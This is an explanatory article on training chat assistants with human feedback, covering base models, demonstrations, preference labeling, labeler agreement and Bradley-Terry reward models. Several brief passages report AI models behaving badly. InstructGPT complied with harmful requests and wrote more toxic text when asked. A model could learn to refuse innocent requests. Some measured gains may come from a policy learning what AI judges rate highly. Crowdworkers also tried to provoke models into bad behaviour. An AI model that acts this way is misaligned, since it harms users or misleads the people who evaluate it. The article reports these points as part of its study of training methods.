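# Training chat assistants with human feedback and reward models, and how far the method carries over to other skills

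## What a pre-trained language model lacks and what the training adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Its best-known products are chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers start from a language model that can only continue text. They train it on examples of good answers, ask people which of several answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score better with the second. Researchers showed in 2017 that this kind of training worked for video games and simulated robots, and five years later it turned language models into a mass-market product. It is harder to say whether collecting examples and preferences would also make a model good at mathematics or programming. That depends on what the model has and lacks before this training starts.

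### Tokens and the base model

A language model takes in and puts out tokens, chunks of text that can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. No list of whole words could be complete, because people keep coining new ones, so developers use an algorithm to build a vocabulary from the chunks that occur most often. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Beam, a model that the company Reflection released in late 2026, has about 152,000, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Older models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as numbered chunks rather than as individual letters.

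Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "students" 3%, with most of the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. A chat assistant generates its answers in the same way, and later training changes only the probabilities.

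Pre-training sets the model's initial probabilities. Developers gather text from web pages, books and program code, have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label anything, which makes training possible on an enormous scale. Pre-training commonly uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). Beam's pre-training used 23.8 trillion.

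A model that has only been through pre-training is a base model, and post-training is everything that comes afterwards. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test the reasoning of base models, uses the same division. It counts "mid-training", a last stretch of next-token prediction on a smaller and often more specialised body of text, as part of pre-training. The division is less clear now that developers include worked-out reasoning in mid-training, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, finds it unclear whether a "true base model", with hardly any ability to reason step by step, still exists. The effects of RLHF are still easier to see in older models, where the two stages were more distinct.

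### What a base model does with a question

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of the company's base model GPT-3 trained with RLHF. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT explained the landing: "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". It added that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see.

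Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting a pattern, as if the prompt had appeared on a random web page. A line like that may well belong to a list of similar lines there, so the continuation was a reasonable prediction, though useless as a reply.

A base model can reply badly even when it has learned the relevant facts. Lambert gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a much later base model, and to Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of it. The base model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then rambles on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 gives the same name in a full sentence that reads like a reply to somebody, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

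A user can get around some of this with a well-built prompt. If the prompt contains a few questions with good answers, another good answer becomes the most likely continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps. Their labelers, hired to write and judge responses, preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to that of GPT-3 with such a prompt 71% of the time. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap, but much of it remained. The requests came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which could have biased the comparison, but the results changed little with requests that customers had sent to GPT-3.

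A base model mostly lacks training that rewards usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already made a more specific criticism of any training that aims only to make human-written text more probable. They argued that it does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model towards all the human writing in the data, including the bad writing. A better objective would have to reflect which outputs people find good, and reinforcement learning offers a way to train on that.

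### Policy, action, reward and episode

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat has two possible actions, turning the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action at the current temperature. The training algorithm receives a reward, a number that is higher when the room is near 70°F. One complete run, from the first action to the last, is an episode. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward, and the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm.

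With a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The thermostat's actions change the temperature it has to deal with next, but in standard RLHF a response has no effect on the next prompt, which comes from a data set. The model gets a prompt, writes a response and receives a reward, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines, where each pull of the lever pays out or doesn't, regardless of earlier pulls.

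The reward also covers the response as a whole. If a three-hundred-word answer contains one false sentence, the algorithm receives a single, somewhat lower number that does not identify the false sentence. The difference shows only over many responses, some with that kind of error and some without. Stiennon and colleagues describe the set-up slightly differently, counting each token as a separate action. But they too give a reward only for the finished summary, and the episode ends with the end-of-text token, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

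This picture fits chat better than it fits the newest uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model runs programs or searches the web and must respond to the results. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows figures from Microsoft AI for one day of a training run. The median attempt at a software-engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with two minutes and one turn for an instruction-following exercise.

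Unlike the thermostat's policy, which starts out random, a language model starts out fluent and well informed, so careless training can spoil it. The thermostat's designer can also write its reward as a formula, whereas nobody has a formula for a good explanation of the moon landing, although most people can tell a good one from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for such tasks, where people recognise the behaviour they want but may not be able to demonstrate it. Asking a person to score every attempt would take too much of people's time, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. The method instead trains a model to predict the person's judgement and uses its predictions as the reward.

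### The three stages

InstructGPT made a three-stage version of this standard for language models. First, people write example responses, called demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce them word by word. Next, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and labelers compare them and judge which is better. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score that predicts how much labelers would like it. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. To limit damage to the model during this stage, the developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty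 that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. They can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's responses and repeat the last two stages.

### From Atari to late 2026

The method reached chat from elsewhere, and has since become one part of something larger.

- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues train agents for Atari games and simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips.
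- September 2020: Stiennon and colleagues use comparisons to train models that summarise Reddit posts.
- January 2022: OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default language model for its customers.
- November 2022: OpenAI (2022) launches ChatGPT, which it trained with the same methods plus a new set of conversations.
- September 2024: OpenAI's o1 shows accuracy on mathematics problems climbing as reinforcement learning gets more computing power.
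- November 2024: the developers of Tülu 3 coin the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the answer and no reward model is necessary.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek popularises RLVR with its reasoning model R1.
- Late 2026: many developers train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical example of the last entry. Its developers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trained twelve specialists for areas such as coding and office work, and then trained a single final model with all twelve as teachers. Reflection trained only two specialists for Beam. One learned software engineering, mathematics and similar work from tasks with automatic checks. The other learned how to behave towards users, and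 its reward for the quality of open-ended conversation came from a model that Reflection calibrated against human judgements, with new ones every two weeks. Developers still use human preferences where quality is partly a matter of taste, but much less elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "it works for other skills"

In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI suggested that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but which were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the procedure could hardly have taught the model much that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training. The example of the 2006 president fits this explanation, since the base model already had the name. As a general argument, though, it is weaker now, because by Lambert's account reinforcement learning tends to use more computing power than pre-training. It is an open question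 whether training on that scale still only brings out existing abilities or teaches new ones.

If training on demonstrations and comparisons can bring out a model's ability to hold a conversation, perhaps it can bring out other skills too. This claim can mean two different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The first is applying the same training method to a new task. A team that wants a model to write good legal contracts would train it on demonstrations and comparisons of contracts. If this works, the method is general, but the team has to collect new data and train again for each task, and it needs people who can tell a good contract from a bad one. Researchers reused the method in this way when they went from Atari games to summaries and then to chat.

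The second is skill transfer, where training on one kind of task improves the model at another for which nobody collected data. This would be far more valuable but is harder to establish. Ouyang and colleagues reported a hint of it. More than 96% of their data was in English and very little concerned programming, yet InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But GPT-3 could also do these things with a careful enough prompt, so InstructGPT may have learned to follow instructions more generally without gaining any new programming skill.

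More recently, Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a long stretch of reinforcement learning that included no search or browsing tasks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. That looks like real transfer between skills. But the training consisted of mathematics, science and programming tasks with checkable answers, so the result provides little evidence about what a model gains from learning to chat. The following sections examine both meanings of the claim.

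## Demonstrations and comparisons: the data people provide

InstructGPT is a good case to follow in detail because OpenAI published a lot about how it collected the model's data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own choices. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with each reply graded out of 7, and said which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with it, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 contractors who filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

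### Where the prompts came from

Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the labelers had to write the first ones. Some were simple tasks, some came with several worked examples, and some imitated uses that people had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained an early model on these, put it on a public test page called the Playground, and collected what customers typed there. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each user. Of the customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 8.4% were chat.

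The training prompts went into three sets of about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The last set needs no labels because the reward model scores the responses. The 13,000 demonstrations also took less writing than one might expect. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs. The researchers turned this into several training examples, each with a different answer for the model to produce and the other pairs as context. The answers were also short. Half of those to labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

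### What supervised fine-tuning teaches

Supervised fine-tuning works like pre-training, except that the text is now a prompt followed by a demonstration. Developers commonly ignore the model's errors on the prompt and count only those on the response, as Meta did for the chat model it describes in *Llama 2* (2023). For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers this loss:

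−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to a token, given all the tokens before it. If the labeler's next word was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 90%.

The model learns from this that an answer should follow a question, roughly how long the answer should be, and when to stop. A few thousand short texts probably can't add much knowledge, but the choice of texts matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on public collections that present standard language-processing tasks as instructions, using about a million examples from FLAN for one and about a million from T0 for the other. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on the labelers' demonstrations.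 The researchers attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that can be scored automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. A team that reuses the recipe for a new task therefore needs demonstrations that resemble the requests it expects, even if it has many examples of other instructions.

The goal isn't to copy the demonstrations exactly, either. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 training passes through theirs. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but people preferred the output of models trained for longer.

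Imitation also limits how good a model can get. According to *Llama 2*, annotators vary a lot in how they write, so the model learns from their careless answers as well as their good ones, and it can perform only as well as the best writers among them. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after its researchers compared 180 of them with the fine-tuned model's own answers and found the model's were often just as good. They moved the annotators' time to comparisons.

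### From one ranking to many pairs

InstructGPT labelers comparing responses first scored each one from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as failing to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, since each response pairs with K−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so 33,207 prompts give between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties.

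Pairs taken from one ranking hold less information than the same number of separate judgements, because some pairs follow from others. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, A must be above C. A labeler who misreads one response out of nine can get eight pairs wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in training. Meta later asked its annotators to choose between two responses, mainly so that it could cover a wider variety of prompts.

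### Instructions, and the conflict between helpful and harmless

Labelers also need to know what "better" means. OpenAI's instructions asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, a truthful response should reject the premise rather than just call the matter unclear.

The three aims conflict when somebody asks for something harmful. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues put it. The researchers explained that prioritizing harmlessness in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse requests. They left this for later work because the right level of refusal depends on the application and a model could easily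 learn to refuse innocent requests too. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

Smaller choices in the instructions can also affect a model's answers. OpenAI told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame. Outsiders can seldom check for such effects, because companies rarely publish their instructions. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on post-training, OpenAI released InstructGPT's instructions but later deleted them. Lambert has put a recovered copy online.

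Anthropic dealt with the conflict by collecting two sets of comparisons, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness set, they asked for help with any task they liked and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

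Because of this conflict, a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, though large models could learn both from a mixture. Bai and colleagues also came to regret having crowdworkers choose the worse response. This made the conversations steadily worse, so models could learn a lot from the data about bad behaviour but less about handling a nasty request well. They advised others to have people choose the better response.

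### How often labelers agree

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had found 73% agreement among researchers comparing summaries.

Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so these labelers did much better than chance, but they were far from unanimous. We can't tell from this figure why they disagreed. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeler finds it 83.6% of the time. Two labelers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726. Now suppose that labelers never make mistakes, but that 55% of the pairs are purely a matter of taste, on which people split evenly. Agreement is then 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725, almost the same.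 Asking more people about each pair will identify the right answer if the disagreement comes from mistakes, but not if it comes from taste, because then there is no right answer. Disagreement about arithmetic problems would all come from mistakes, while disagreement about chat responses presumably comes from both.

Asking the same person twice can help separate the two. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, and the task differs from InstructGPT's. Still, if people disagree with themselves this often, it would be wrong to attribute all the disagreement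 between labelers to differing tastes.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. The clearest comparison is in *Llama 2*, which measures agreement on two tasks with the same kind of statistic, one that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When people judged which response was more helpful, agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55, and it was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Agreement averaged 0.92 when people judged whether a response from Meta's own model broke the safety rules.

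More recent agreement figures come from harder material. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three PhD-level annotators per task compared long research reports that had received similar scores. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their choices, and the developers discarded the cases that stayed unresolved. Discussion probably corrected some oversights, which are easy to make in a long report, but some annotators may have just given in. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text, gave its three annotators written criteria, but its developers still discarded 15% of the examples because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

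Raw agreement rates can make labels look more reliable than they are. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four AI judges to check whether legal answers stuck to their sources, and the judges agreed 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the answers got the same label, "fully supported". Judges who assigned that label at random at the same rate would agree on it 74% of the time (0.86²), so much of the 84.3% agreement could be due to chance.

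Disagreement between labellers often doesn't show up in the data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one person each, because of cost. Anthropic left out ties and the weakest preferences, so its data show clearer preferences than its crowdworkers had. It also didn't select crowdworkers for their agreement with others, and when its researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', they agreed only about 63% of the time.

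A few public data sets keep several people's labels for each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them and treats a split vote as information about how divided people are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that are logically inconsistent but keeps those that reflect a real difference of opinion. For example, if two annotators prefer the same response, but one grades the rejected response "normal" and the other grades it "bad", it keeps both grades.

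### Repeated rounds

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic and Meta collected comparisons repeatedly as they updated their models. Anthropic updated its reward model and assistant roughly every week for about five weeks and had crowdworkers judge each new assistant. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model.

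Developers need to collect comparisons repeatedly because a reward model learns from responses people have already judged. As the assistant improves, its responses become less like those, and the reward model scores them less reliably. New comparisons of the latest model's responses correct this.

It also means that comparisons may lose value when a team moves them to another model. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects reported in 2024 that a team at Hugging Face had tried to reuse one model's preference data for another, under a small paid contract, and failed. Meta, however, added about 1.5 million public comparisons to its own and saw no harm from them, but its own collection was large and fresh.

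### AI-written demonstrations and AI feedback

Lambert's rule of thumb for the earlier models was 10,000 good demonstrations and 100,000 preferences. By 2024, according to Interconnects, the leading developers had largely stopped buying demonstrations, because models wrote better ones than people did for most tasks. They still bought preferences. Meta trained Llama 3.1 over six rounds of preference data, and Interconnects guessed from the Llama 2 figures and rumours that the cost was $10 million to $20 million or more.

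AI systems can supply the comparisons too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, people write a list of principles. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers serve as demonstrations. For the comparisons, a model judges which of two responses fits the principles better. People still decide what counts as good, but they do so by writing the principles once instead of judging each pair.

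*Tulu 3* (2024) shows how far a public project could get in this way. Its developers began with millions of prompts, some from public data sets and some written by models. They collected responses from their own fine-tuned model and several others, then used AI judgements to turn the responses into preferences. The final set had 354,192 preferences, about ten times the number of prompts for which InstructGPT's labelers had ranked responses, though not necessarily more pairs. Training on them raised the smallest model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 12.4 to 33.5. A language model also judges that test, so some of the gain may come from learning what AI judges rate highly. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a larger set, with roughly a million AI-generated preferences.

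An AI judge is cheap and its judgments don't degrade with fatigue, but it replaces forty people's tastes with one model's preferences. The people's disagreements disappear from the data even though nobody has resolved them.

Some comparisons need no judge, human or AI. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. Developers run the request with and without the lowercase condition, then mark the lowercase answer as better. In mathematics, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. This method is quite reliable, but it works only where a program can check the difference.

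### What people are paid to do in 2026

It is hard to say how much of the data still comes from people. Lambert calls the collection of preferences the most opaque part of post-training, and very few developers both release human preferences and explain how they gathered them. Some developers still collect them, as Reflection did for Beam.

Companies still spend heavily on human work. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and much of the first few batches is thrown out while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion for 2025. Those sums cover every kind of data work, so we can't tell from them how much was spent on judging chat answers.

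The work has moved towards specialists. Sacra's *Expert Judgment Complements Synthetic Data*, a piece of investor research, reports that the data company Mercor pays professionals in fields such as medicine and law roughly $50 to $100 an hour. Much of what experts produce now goes into tests, grading criteria and practice environments, where a model carries out a task in many steps. Scale says that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve such environments, according to Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure*.

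These wages allow a rough estimate of the cost of repeating InstructGPT's data collection for a profession. OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, so a similar general team would leave much of the specialist work undone. If a doctor or lawyer needed an hour for each of 13,000 demonstrations, wages for the demonstrations would total between $650,000 and $1.3 million, and comparing responses would add to that.

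## The reward model: turning comparisons into a score

InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every response the policy writes during training. The reward model supplies these scores. Training one requires an assumption about how a response's score relates to people's choices, and most developers use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

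### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a strength, which is a positive number. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. If one response has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, people prefer the first 75% of the time. Nobody can observe the strengths, so developers infer them from the results of comparisons.

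A neural network's output can be negative, so developers write each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number. For two responses to the same prompt, with scores r₁ and r₂, this gives:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(first preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

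Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a long product. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and changing the sign gives something to lower rather than raise. Each pair then contributes this loss:

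loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the labeler prefers the first. If the labeler chose the first, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler chose the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training changes the scores in proportion to how wrong the prediction was (0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second), so pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly affect it.

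Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation. It assumes that preferences are consistent. If A scores 0.8 above B and B scores 0.8 above C, then A scores 1.6 above C, and people should choose A over C 83% of the time. But people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can represent that cycle.

The loss also ignores how strongly a labeler preferred the chosen response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores, so that a strongly preferred response had to score well above the other before the loss became small. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training grew. The developers of the Starling chat models used another variant that works on whole rankings. It multiplies the probability that the top response beats all the others by the probability that the second beats all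 those below it, and so on down the list.

### Why scores have no natural zero

Adding 10 to both scores in the example would leave the gap at 0.8, so the prediction wouldn't change. Labelers also compare only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 10 to every score for only one prompt and still predict every choice equally well. A poem that scores 2 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer to a tax question that scores 1.

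Developers therefore have to choose what a score of 0 means. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores from InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The shift didn't change which response to a prompt scored highest.

### Inside the model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each token, a language model produces a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and its last layer converts that list into one number for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The score is the sum at the end of the response, when the model has processed the prompt and the whole answer.

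The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the length of the list as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, so the new layer has only thousands of weights. But training also adjusts the rest of the network, and the reward model starts with what the language model has learned about language.

Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for the InstructGPT model with 175 billion, which saved a lot of computing power. They also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as the starting point for the value function, an estimate of future reward that their reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

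Shuffling the pairs from all the rankings together made the reward model overfit because each response in a ranking of nine could then lead to eight separate updates. The researchers therefore put all the pairs from a prompt's K responses (36 pairs for nine responses) into one update and averaged their losses:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × the sum of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all its pairs

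Averaging over the pairs from each prompt stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four. It also takes less compute, because the model scores each response once and reuses that score in every pair, so nine responses need nine passes through the model instead of 72.

### How accurate it can be

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labelers shared. However, the labelers all worked from the same instructions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models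 would predict the wider public's preferences.

InstructGPT's reward model had an accuracy of 72.4%, close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. Guessing would give 50%, but no model can reliably predict a choice on which people are evenly split. The best possible accuracy depends on how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from taste. If it were all mistakes, a perfect reward model would match the labelers 83.6% of the time, and if it were all taste, only 72.6%. The true limit lies somewhere between the two, so InstructGPT's reward model might have been anywhere from almost perfect to about 11 points below the best possible accuracy.

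### What one score does to disagreement

Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of person is asking. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance that the short answer wins. To predict that, the model must score the short answer higher than the long one by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The 0.41 difference in score correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer the short answer. But when the score is used as a reward, the policy earns 0.41 more for a short answer to every prompt. The policy with the highest score therefore always gives short answers, and the other 40% of people never get the kind they prefer.

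The KL penalty limits this, but usually not by much. The optimal policy's odds of writing a short answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(0.41/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, a β of 1 gives 60% short answers, the same as the split among people. In *RewardBench 2*, a study of how to test reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a β of 0.05. At that weight, the policy in this example would write about 3,300 short answers for every long one.

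The same gap of 0.41 could come from a population in which everybody slightly prefers short answers but chooses inconsistently. Short answers for everyone would then be fine. The gap would also be the same if the 40% cared far more about length than the 60% did. The choice of labelers matters too, because if 60% of them had preferred long answers, the policy would have learned to write those instead.

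The averaging is a problem only for preferences that people have but don't state in the prompt. If a user asks for two sentences, the reward model can learn that people prefer short answers to that prompt.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

One remedy is to give the reward model information about the person. VPL infers a hidden description of a user from some of the user's comparisons, and PAL treats each person's taste as a mixture of a few common types. GPO predicts a group's preferences from a small number of examples, while SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user and adds it to the prompt.

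*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods alongside ordinary reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, an AI model wrote one response that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators gave both kinds of response fairly similar marks for general quality, but on the user's own criteria, the responses written to meet them averaged above 4.8 out of 5 and the others below 1.5.

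The best result in any subject area was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. In the main test, the general models saw only the question and the two responses, with no information about the user, so this score reflects personalisation less than it seems to. Ma and colleagues think the models beat chance because personal criteria overlap with what people generally like. The responses that ignored the user's criteria were also slightly worse overall, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

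Adding the user's past questions to the input made the general models less accurate. They did better when another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. The four personalised methods scored between 49% and 68%, no better than the best general models. The test put some of them at a disadvantage because they rely on several questions from each user, and the data had only one.

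Personal reward models therefore need data that developers often lack. The policy also needs information about the user to adapt its answers to that user's taste. Otherwise, developers have to train and run a separate policy for each group.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, point out that labeling every pair with a panel of N reward models takes N times as much compute as using one. They train a router that picks one model for each pair, and report better results than with any single reward model or with the whole panel. The router picks the model most likely to give the right label, so it helps when one reward model is good at mathematics and another at conversation, but not when two users want different things.

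### Critiques and step-by-step scores

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they read a response and output a single number. A generative reward model writes a critique before giving a score or naming the better response. Any capable chat model can do this if given instructions for judging, and developers also train models specifically for the job. Writing a critique takes more computation than producing one number, but it lets the model check a calculation or a quotation before it decides.

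A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lambert says it is usually trained on solutions with each step labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. If the model gives four steps a 98%, 95%, 30% and 90% chance of being correct, developers can average the figures or take the lowest. The lowest figure points to the third step as the likely error. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions labelled right or wrong, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, recommends process reward models where the quality of each step matters, because an outcome model cannot distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

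Step scores work well for mathematics, where researchers first showed their value, but they are much less useful for a letter of condolence, which doesn't divide into correct and incorrect steps.

### What better data can do

Much of the recent progress in scalar reward models has come from cleaning up the comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and kept 26 million. They trained eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

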